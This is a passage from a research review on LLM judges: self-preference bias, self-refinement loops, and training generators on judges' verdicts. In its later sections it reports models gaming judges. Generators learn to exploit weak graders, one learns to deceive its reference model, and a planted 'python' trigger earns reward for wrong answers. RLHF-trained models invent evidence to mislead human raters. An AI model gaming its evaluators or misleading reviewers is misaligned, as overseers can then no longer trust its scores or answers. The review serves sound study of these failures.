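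*Verification Mirage* points out that a judge's stubbornness about a wrong answer may have nothing to do with who wrote it. To isolate the effect of authorship, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The table gives their results for six sizes of Qwen 2.5 on open-ended requests. The last column is the effect of authorship alone, in percentage points.

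| Judge | How often it chose its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judges were close to guessing and showed no sign of favouring themselves. Larger judges made fewer mistakes, but self-preference accounted for a growing share of those mistakes, about half for the 32B model. A panel of three other models judged which answers were inferior, and it may have underrated some of them. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the same control to several earlier studies, only about half of the reported cases of self-preference remained statistically significant.

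Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer whichever order the two appeared in, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a large model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. More capable models showed no sign of being fairer.

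Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which answers were equally good, and their errors could explain some of the results. If they overrated Claude's answers, a Claude that judged accurately would appear biased against itself. Human experts agreed with the two models' groupings on about 80% of deliberately difficult pairs. The tasks were everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, so the study shows which of two acceptable answers a judge prefers, not whether it accepts false ones.

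### Length, tone and order

Krumdick and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that the length, order and tone of answers strongly influence judges. One of these, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025), concluded that judges give too much weight to writing style and don't adequately capture correctness.

The baseline rates from Yang and colleagues imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 3 12B chose the same answer whichever came first on about 84% of pairs, but Llama 3.1 8B did so on only 16% and Llama 3.2 3B on about 1%. The smallest model was one of the three with almost no self-preference, but only because its choice nearly always depended on which answer came first. Two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, were consistent on only about 21% of pairs, perhaps because the prompt asked for a single letter. Order can't affect a judge that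 marks one answer at a time, but these results show that a small change in presentation can change some judges' choices.

One attractive feature may also raise a judge's opinion of everything else about an answer. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the judge pick a winner on each of relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority. Self-preference among the strongly biased models fell by 31.5% on average. But the original method scored each answer on its own instead of comparing the two, so the improvement may not come from splitting up the criteria.

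Good presentation can be a useful clue to correctness when answers come from many models, because better models probably write more carefully as well as more accurately. In a loop, one generator writes all the answers, and its wrong answers are likely to be as fluent as its right ones, so the clue is of little use. GPT-4o also wrote both answers in each JudgeBench pair, and judges did badly on them, so a judge can be misled without a difference in style.

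None of these results shows how many wrong answers judges accept because of style alone. A direct test would give judges the same wrong answer in a plain version and a polished one, and compare the false acceptance rates.

### An illustration: two alarms and one battery

In this invented example, a vaccine fridge has two alarms, each of which fails on 2% of nights. They share a battery that is flat on 1% of nights, which disables both. Their other faults are unrelated. How often do both alarms fail on the same night?

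A small model begins its solution by stating that the alarms fail independently because they are separate devices. It multiplies 2% by 2% to get 0.04%, then converts that to one night in 2,500, or about once in seven years. The writing is clear and each step follows from the one before.

The first step is false because the alarms share a battery, which disables both of them on 1% of nights. The other faults add about 0.01%, so both alarms fail on about 1.01% of nights, or between three and four times a year.

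A larger judge might be unable to combine the shared fault with the separate ones. It could then check only the multiplication and the conversion to years, and would find them correct. Or it might solve the problem itself and also assume independence, as many textbook exercises about two devices do. It would then get 0.04% and treat the match as confirmation.

If the judge comes from the same family as the generator, the solution may also read much like one the judge would have written, which could lead an unsure judge to accept it. The remark about seven years might have the same effect, because it makes the writer seem to have thought about what the number means.

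To find the cause, a developer could have the judge solve the problem several times without seeing the solution. Widely varying answers would suggest that it can't solve the problem, and repeated answers of 0.04% would suggest that it has the same blind spot as the generator. If it gets 1.01% every time, it can solve the problem, and something in the solution misled it. The developer could then have an unrelated model reword the solution, or cut the remark about seven years, and see whether the verdict changes. If the judge were given 1.01% as a reference answer, it would probably reject the solution whatever the cause, but it might still miss the false first step.

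## Experiments on revising an answer again and again

In self-refinement, a false rejection can lead the generator to spoil a right answer.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Self-Refine*. A model writes a draft and then, given a different prompt, criticises it, ideally naming a particular fault and a way to fix it. The same model then revises the draft with the earlier drafts and comments in view. It repeats the criticism and revision until the criticism includes a signal to stop or it reaches a set limit on rounds, which was four in their experiments.

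In the example of the vaccine fridge whose two alarms share a battery, the right figure is 1.01%. If the draft gives 0.04% and the judge overlooks the battery, the judge may find nothing to criticise, and the loop stops with the error in place. Or it may criticise only the wording, and the generator then improves the wording but keeps the error. If the draft gives 1.01% and the judge objects that separate devices fail independently, the generator may well change the answer to 0.04%. The next round is unlikely to change it back, because a judge that assumes independence will agree with the new figure.

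### Counting repaired and spoiled answers

Whether a round of revision raises accuracy depends on the share of wrong answers it corrects and the share of right answers it makes wrong. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers from a strong generator and 1,000 from a weak one if each round corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong.

| | Strong generator | Weak generator |
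|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 900 | 600 |
| Round 1, wrong to right | 30 | 120 |
| Round 1, right to wrong | 90 | 60 |
| Right after round 1 | 840 | 660 |
| Round 2, wrong to right | 48 | 102 |
| Round 2, right to wrong | 84 | 66 |
| Right after round 2 | 804 | 696 |

The same process makes the strong generator worse and the weak one better, because the strong generator has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. If *b* is the accuracy before a round, *r* the share of wrong answers repaired and *h* the share of right answers spoiled, the change in accuracy is

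$$\Delta = (1-b)\,r - b\,h$$

If the two rates never changed, both generators would end up at the same accuracy, *r/(r + h)*, which is 75% here. In practice *r* probably falls from round to round, because the early rounds repair the easy errors.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, used this formula to analyse 29 open models that each revised their answers once without outside help. The tests were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (questions about cause and effect). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But 89% of its first answers were right, so it spoiled more answers (159) than it repaired (122). On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B repaired the same share of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones.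 Its accuracy still rose from 17% to 43%, because it had so few right answers to lose.

That second result looks suspicious. The same 8B model solved 46% of a set of competition problems in *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), so a score of 17% on grade-school problems suggests that something was wrong with the first answers, such as their format or a length limit. Revision may have fixed that rather than errors in the maths. Zhang also ran different models under different settings and could not match every result to its saved settings.

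The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, and average accuracy fell with every prompt, though least with a neutral one. Prompts that pushed the models harder to change their answers led them to correct more wrong answers, but to spoil even more right ones.

### The dispute over the early results

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al.) tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average gain from revision of about 20 percentage points. In one task, the model had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given words, and revision raised GPT-4's score from 15% to 45%. Most of the gains came in the first rounds.

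Maths was the exception. GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1% on grade-school problems, and GPT-3.5 did not improve at all. The models rarely noticed their errors, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that "everything looks good". They could repair some errors, though, and the gain rose to more than five points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong.

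Other early papers did report large gains on reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced several of these gains to the use of an answer key. The system stopped revising as soon as the key showed that an answer was right, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. In a test on 200 grade-school problems, GPT-4 got 191 right before any revision. Revising with the key raised this to 195, but without the key it fell to 183 after one round and 178 after two.

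GPT-3.5 fell much further on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Its accuracy dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, whereas with the answer key it rose to 89.7%. The wrong options often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer nudges it towards another option. The gain with the key is partly artificial, because learning that one option is wrong leaves fewer to choose from.

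Huang and colleagues found that, for the sentence-writing task, the feedback prompt in *Self-Refine* explained the task better than the first prompt did. When they wrote a fuller first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for the original loop after revision. Revising these better drafts lowered the score to 75.1%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the dispute and concluded that researchers had been answering different questions. Some asked whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided. Others gave the model outside information, or asked whether revision beats other ways of using the same compute. Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which only prompting a model to check itself improved its best first answers on general tasks.

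Revision could work on tasks that are unusually easy to check. A model asked to name politicians born in New York, for example, can check each name separately. Revision also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after training on large sets of corrections, often more than 100,000. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models could generally use good feedback but could not produce it.

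They also found that few studies had compared revision with a strong alternative. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for a variant in which three copies of ChatGPT criticise each other's answers. After nine responses, the copies reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Bilal and colleagues later got better results by combining revision with voting. Four small open models each wrote eight drafts of a maths solution, criticised and revised every draft four times, and took a majority vote. On most of the tests this beat a vote among the eight original drafts. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved the most, from 29.4% to 58.0% on MATH-500. But each round used three model calls per draft, so the full method needed 104 calls, compared with 8 for the plain vote. When Qwen rewrote its drafts without the criticism, it still scored 55.6%, so nearly all of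 its gain came from rewriting and voting rather than judging.

### When the scores rise and the answers don't

A loop can also reward changes that improve nothing. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models translate sentences from Yoruba and three other languages into English, then criticise and revise the translations for up to ten rounds. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with five points off for each major error and one for each minor error.

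One sentence to be translated described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's first translation described four rats without diabetes that had since developed it, and both GPT-4 and a human marker scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation still described "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 raised its score to a perfect 0, but the human's score stayed at −11.

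Over ten rounds, the scores that GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations rose, while an automatic comparison with reference translations showed no improvement. A graduate student scored 50 of the Yoruba translations from before and after the ten rounds. The gap between GPT-4's scores and the student's grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points.

Xu and colleagues call the gap "self-bias", but some of its growth would occur with any judge whose scores are noisy. A loop that keeps a revision only when its score goes up will keep some that scored higher by chance, along with real improvements. Xu and colleagues did find that models overrated another system's translations after rewording them in their own style, which suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. The revisions also improved fluency over the rounds, according to an automatic measure.

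*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored each essay and commented on it, and another copy rewrote it, for five rounds. Three people with a background in the humanities marked every version against the same criteria the model used, and no one saw two versions of the same essay.

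When GPT-3.5 was both generator and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then dropped in the last round. Human scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds too.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so the gap did not arise simply because the model is a poor marker of essays. The gap also shrank, and was no longer statistically significant, when the judge and the writer saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. These results support Anthropic's advice to use a reviewer with a fresh context, although they come from two old models and 23 essays.

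### Letting the judge refuse a revision

If revision spoils right answers, the judge can compare the old and new versions and keep the one it rates higher. For the strong generator in the table, a round repairs 30 wrong answers and spoils 90 right ones. A judge that accepts every repair must reject more than 60 of the 90 spoiled answers for the round to help. If it also rejects half of the repairs, it must reject more than 75.

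*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses such a loop to produce training data. Llama 3.3-70B revises an answer, compares the revision with the previous version, and stops the first time it doesn't prefer the revision. GPT-4 evaluated the results. After one or two rounds, the loop did no better than revising without a judge. With more rounds, GPT-4 preferred the loop's answers in up to 72.5% of comparisons. Without the judge, answers grew longer and their quality went up and down. The fifth revision beat the second only 33% of the time, compared with 81% when the judge could reject revisions.

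Most of this evidence consists of one model's judgments of another's output, and the two models may share preferences. Cayir and colleagues could check the answers on one task, finding an acronym for a title. The loop got 81.2% right, compared with 74.8% for a single attempt.

They also tested the judge's reliability by repeating its comparisons with the two versions in random order. It always preferred the first revision to the original, but its consistency fell to 80% within four revisions. When it compared the last version it had accepted with the one it had refused, its choice was nearly random, so chance largely determined where the loop stopped.

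Refusing revisions doesn't always help. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* tested a different acceptance rule with two small Qwen3 models on six benchmarks.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found that the first correction brought most of the gain. A second or third round brought no benefit when the system accepted only further revisions that raised its own score. When it accepted every revision, the smaller model kept improving through three rounds and the larger one through two, so the score requirement had presumably been blocking some useful changes.

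In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu explains why a good rule is hard to find. A revision can only do harm if the first answer was right, so telling harmful revisions from helpful ones requires knowing whether the first answer was right. This is true by definition, but it gives researchers something they can measure. Hu had open models answer questions, mostly multiple choice, and then told them that several peers disagreed. Hu tested how well each model's stated confidence, output probabilities and internal activity indicated whether its first answer had been right. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the best signal ranked the right one higher between 64% and 89% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

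That wasn't enough to filter revisions well. A rule based on confidence blocked about 95% of the harmful revisions, but also most of the helpful ones. The signals were no clearer in a 72B model than in much smaller ones. Hu's models were told only that others disagreed, without any argument, so real criticism might give them more evidence to use. The limit also applies only to the generator's judgment of its own answer. A separate judge that is better at recognising this generator's right answers, or that can run a test, could filter revisions more accurately.

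Zhang trained small classifiers on labeled examples to predict, from the first answer alone, whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier to choose which answers to revise eliminated that gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't establish that the test data was kept separate from the tuning.

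### Do reasoning models revise better?

Reasoning models already check their work as they write, which Lu and colleagues suggest may leave little for a later review to find. Some older models also correct themselves. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that a range of open models often corrected them within the same response, even without training for long reasoning. This result is more encouraging than the blind spot that Tsui measured.

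Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tested 34 models, including several leading reasoning models of 2025, on 1,000 problems in law, maths, the humanities and eight other fields. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. Each model wrote an answer and then had four chances to improve it without any feedback.

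| Model | First answer | After four chances to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 6.9% |

Revision no longer made answers worse for the best reasoning models, as it had for GPT-4 in 2023, but it raised their scores by only about two points on average. Some models gained more in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

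DeepSeek-R1 seems to have stopped looking for errors after its first answer. Its reasoning became about 70% shorter in later rounds and contained far fewer signs of checking. On one probability problem, it tried several approaches at first, but by the third round it only confirmed that its solution was consistent and needed no changes.

The errors that remain may also be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models over three rounds. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving, reaching correction rates of 68% and 61%, while a DeepSeek model levelled off at 20% after the first round. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors more often came from setting up the problem wrongly. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger generators make fewer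 visible mistakes.

### What stops the improvement

A loop may level off because the judge doesn't notice the remaining faults, because the generator can't repair them, or because neither has the information needed. Lee and colleagues separated the first two by giving models more help, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's main difficulty was finding what was wrong. When it could see the checklist, but not which items it had failed, its pass rate after revision rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. When it learned after each round which items it had failed, the rate reached 94.7%. When it learned about only half of the items, it fixed those and still struggled with the rest.

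Llama-3.1-8B got the same detailed feedback but passed only 30.1%, up from 1.4%, so it often failed to fix a fault even when told what it was. GPT-5 also reached only 79.0%, below several models that had started with lower scores. The comparison probably overstates how well models can repair their work, because Lee and colleagues wrote most of the checklists from reference answers. A checklist item can therefore give away part of the solution, which gives the model new information as well as better judging.

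In a similar experiment on translation, Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own feedback with comments from a separate model that could see the reference translation. These comments gave the place, type and severity of each error but not the correction. GPT-4 then revised its translation to describe four-month-old mice that had once been diabetic instead of rats, and the score from human raters rose from −11 to −1. GPT-4 had already been able to translate the sentence, so the obstacle was its own judging.

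*GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used a program as the judge. The task was to generate networks that meet stated conditions, such as being a tree with ten points, and the program listed the conditions each attempt broke.

This removes most of the judge's errors, but the answers still stopped improving. GPT-4o-mini's quality score rose from 0.800 with a limit of one round to 0.821 with a limit of five, and limits of up to 20 brought no clear further gain. The remaining problems were either ones the generator could not fix or ones the program did not check for.

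Feedback mattered more than the number of rounds. Trying again without feedback produced no gain, while learning only whether an attempt had passed or failed produced about three-quarters of the gain from full details.

One group of tasks, which asked for networks typical of a particular field, such as social networks or molecules, did not improve at all. The score stayed between 0.750 and 0.754 in all 24 combinations of round limit and feedback. The networks already met nearly all of the program's conditions. They scored badly because their labels and text didn't resemble those of real examples, and the feedback didn't describe real examples. Adding three examples to the prompt raised the score from 0.744 to 0.798. Wei and colleagues conclude that these tasks need outside information rather than more rounds.

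The earlier results fit the same division. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 corrected four of its nine errors once the answer key pointed them out, so judging was the obstacle for those four. It couldn't correct the other five within two rounds. For the essays, the judge was at least part of the problem, since a fresh copy of the same model marked them more accurately. In *Refine-n-Judge*, the judge was guessing by the time the loop stopped, but the cause is unclear because no one tested whether the generator could have improved its answers further with better feedback.

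## Experiments on training a model on a judge's verdicts

Resampling and self-refinement change the answers but not the generator. If the generator is trained on the judge's verdicts, a mistake by the judge can affect everything the generator writes afterwards.

In the simplest version, the developer fine-tunes the generator on the answers that the judge accepts, to make similar answers more likely, then repeats the cycle with the new generator. Reinforcement learning instead uses the judge's score as a reward. It makes answers that score above the average for their question more likely and those below it less likely.

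### Why the gains run out

Suppose 60 of a generator's 100 answers are right, 20 contain errors that the judge usually detects, and 20 contain errors that it never detects. The judge accepts all 60 right answers, 4 of the answers with detectable errors, and all 20 with undetectable errors. Of these 84 accepted answers, 60 are right, so if the generator reproduces this mix exactly after fine-tuning on them, its accuracy rises from 60% to 71.4%.

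The second round adds 2.8 points and the third only 0.6, because few noticeable errors are left to remove. Accuracy can't pass 75%, since there are still three right answers for each one with an unnoticed error. As the noticeable errors disappear, the share of answers with unnoticed errors rises from 20% to nearly 25%.

Song and colleagues ran this cycle on grade-school maths with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each judging its own answers. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. On the harder MATH problems, this took about four rounds. When the 7B model judged by giving only the probability that an answer was correct, without written reasoning, the gap nearly disappeared after one round.

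Models that stop improving after similar amounts of training can still differ in final quality. Before training, the 7B model was right 53% of the time and the 72B model 75%. A gap of zero means only that a model's verdicts no longer help separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and a weak model can reach that point with many errors left. In the example, a weaker generator with 30 right answers, 35 noticeable errors and 35 unnoticed ones would level off just as quickly, but at 46% instead of 75%.

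In the first round, the 7B and 14B models gained more accuracy than the gap could explain, because fine-tuning also taught them to write their answers in the format the test required.

Training also narrowed the range of problems the 7B model could solve. After each round, it found a right answer to more questions when given a few attempts at each, but to fewer when given many, up to 128. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge failed to recognise rare right answers, so training removed them. When they repeated the experiment, using correct labels prevented the loss, but using the 72B model as judge did not, because on some questions the generator settled on a wrong answer that the 72B model accepted.

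This kind of loss may not show up in single-attempt accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes training in which a model's most common answer to each question served as the answer key. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solvable to unsolvable and 0.7% went the other way, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose.

### An equation for the learning curve

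In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the whole course of training in which a model scores a batch of its own answers and trains on the one it picks. They measure ability by uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer, so lower is better. Solving ability, *U_s*, is the average uncertainty of a single sampled answer. Judging ability, *U_v*, is the average uncertainty of the answer the model picks from a batch.

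$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx k(U_s - U_v) - b$$

Here *t* is training time, and *α*, *β*, *k* and *b* are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Both kinds of uncertainty fall at a speed proportional to *E*, which grows with the gap between them. Solving improves faster than judging (*α* is larger than *β*), so the gap closes and both slow down. The solution is an exponential approach to a limit:

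$$U_s(t) \approx U_{s,\infty} + A\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

*U_v* follows the same kind of curve, and the gap settles at *b/k*, which may be above zero.

The starting gap has a large effect on the limit. If *α* is three times *β* and *b* is zero, a model that starts at 10 on solving and 8 on judging (lower is better) ends at 7 on both. If judging starts at 6 instead, both end at 4, so a better judge gives a better final model. But if solving starts at 12 and judging at 8, both end at 6. Under these equations, then, a worse generator with an equally good judge finishes ahead of a better one, which is hard to believe. The equations may describe the shape of one training run better than they predict the effect of a different start.

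Sun and colleagues fitted the curves to ten rounds of training with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on two sets of maths problems, MATH and GSM8K. The exponential fit explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 45% for MATH and from 73% to 89% for GSM8K.

The fit is good evidence that improvement levels off, but weaker evidence that the gap causes it. Training directly minimises *U_v*, so *U_v* should fall whether or not the theory is right. Many flattening curves also look roughly exponential over ten points. Uncertainty also falls when a model grows more confident in a wrong answer. The rise in accuracy shows that this wasn't the main effect here, but it could be with a worse judge.

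They also used answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, in place of some that the models had picked. On MATH, this raised final accuracy by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with training on their own choices alone. On GSM8K, it made almost no difference for Phi-4-mini and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 0.8 points. Both models had already reached about 89% on GSM8K without DeepSeek-V3's answers, and DeepSeek-V3 scored only 91%.

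### When more training makes the answers worse

A judge that also rejects some right answers can not only stop the model from improving but make it worse. The next table shows the first example again, with a judge that rejects one right answer in ten.

| Rounds of training | Right answers | Answers with unnoticed errors | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 78% |
| 1 | 69% | 26% | 89% |
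| 2 | 70% | 29% | 92% |
| 3 | 68% | 31% | 93% |
| 5 | 64% | 36% | 94% |
| 10 | 51% | 49% | 95% |

Accuracy peaks after two rounds and then falls, but the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the model was still improving. Each round removes a tenth of the right answers and none of the errors the judge misses, much as a long chain of checks did in one of Han's examples.

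Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern, called over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human marking was too expensive to repeat throughout training, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained generators against imperfect copies of it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose with the square root of the distance between the trained model and the original, then declined.

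The decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same amount to every score. Its scores are all wrong, but they still rank the answers correctly, so selecting by them does no harm. The harmful errors are those that favour something the generator can learn to produce more often.

In 2026, several groups found the same rise and fall with language models as judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, marked each answer against a list of criteria, and its marks served as the reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much, marked answers to a separate set of questions. Scores from both judges rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined,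 while the cheap judge's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

One judge may simply be stricter than another, so the size of the difference between their scores proves little. But a constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score falls while the other rises. Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, which made it harder for the generator to exploit any one of them. In the science experiment, the score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

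### Does a stronger judge prevent it?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares two training runs that used the same generator, Qwen2.5-7B, and differed only in the judge. On medical criteria, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models 83% of the time, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 92%.

With the weak judge, the generator's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. The share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Generators with 14 and 32 billion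 parameters gave nearly the same result with the weak judge.

So a judge's error rate measured before training can be far lower than its error rate on the answers that training produces. The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. Each setting had only one training run, and the panel consisted of models, which may share some of the judges' errors.

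Even a strong judge can't correct for faults that its criteria leave out. When the panel compared answers using the criteria, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions. Without the criteria, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little of it penalised false statements.

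Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, followed Gao's design more closely. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference and trained Qwen3 models of different sizes to imitate its scores. Every generator trained against a judge that scored without first reasoning ended up over-optimised, although with larger judges the reference score peaked higher and declined later.

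Judges that learned to reason like the reference model seemed to avoid the problem, since the reference score kept rising. But Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the best-scoring generator had learned to deceive the reference model too. That generator also scored well on a public benchmark with a different judge. This result weakens the evidence from any experiment that uses a stronger model as ground truth, including the two on medical questions. In those two experiments the reference scores fell or stalled, so the generators had not learned to fool the reference models in the same way, but a rising score would have been harder to interpret.

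### Random errors and errors that a generator can learn

The evidence Gupta and Joshi collected suggests that the kind of error a judge makes matters more than its error rate. If the errors are random, a right answer still earns more reward on average than a wrong one. The difference equals the judge's true positive rate minus its false acceptance rate, and shrinking it mostly slows learning. In one of the experiments they describe, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without reversals. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

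A generator can learn to trigger an error that depends on a feature of the answer. Egashira and colleagues rewarded wrong answers to arithmetic problems if they contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the rewards were correct. When a trigger worked only half the time, the generator didn't exploit it, because right answers received more reward.

The same distinction explains why training can do more harm than resampling with the same judge. Resampling draws from a fixed generator, so a rare error that the judge accepts stays rare among the sampled answers. Training makes the error more common each time the judge rewards it. But the generator has to produce the error at least occasionally for this to happen, so an unusual weakness in a judge may never matter.

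A model's accuracy can rise even when the judge's verdicts weren't useful. Gupta and Joshi also discuss an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains mostly disappeared with other model families and on a newer test. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may have already seen the older test questions. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so this problem affects much of the field.

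### People as the judge

Training can exploit human judges too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied ordinary training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was right, and compared the verdicts with the ground truth.

Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's false acceptance rate rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems. The trained models sometimes invented evidence or quoted selectively from the passages, and they wrote programs that were harder to read, although no one had asked them to mislead anyone. The time limit probably made the evaluators easier to fool, but people who mark answers for a living also work under time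 pressure.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

The best evidence against a fixed ceiling comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a strong model on those labels, errors included. The strong model became more accurate than the weak one, which it could not have done by only imitating the weak model's labels.

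The student usually outperformed its teacher. To measure the improvement, the researchers compared the student with the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and that model. The main result, as summarised in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), is that a GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial fraction of the gap. The best results on language tasks came from a method that also reinforced the student's own confident predictions. Students typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is a judge's task.

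A student can beat its teacher because it doesn't learn all of the teacher's errors. A strong model has already learned a lot about the task in training. If the teacher's errors are scattered, they act as noise, and the correct rule may be the easiest one for the student to learn. If the errors follow a simple rule, the student can learn that rule instead. In the example of the two fridge alarms, a student would probably learn the mistake of a teacher that always treats separate devices as independent.

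Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for a simple class of learners. They split the teacher's error into a part that the student can represent, and so inherits, and a part that it can't represent, and so filters out. Then

$$\text{student's error} = \text{inherited error} + \text{error from the student's own limits}$$

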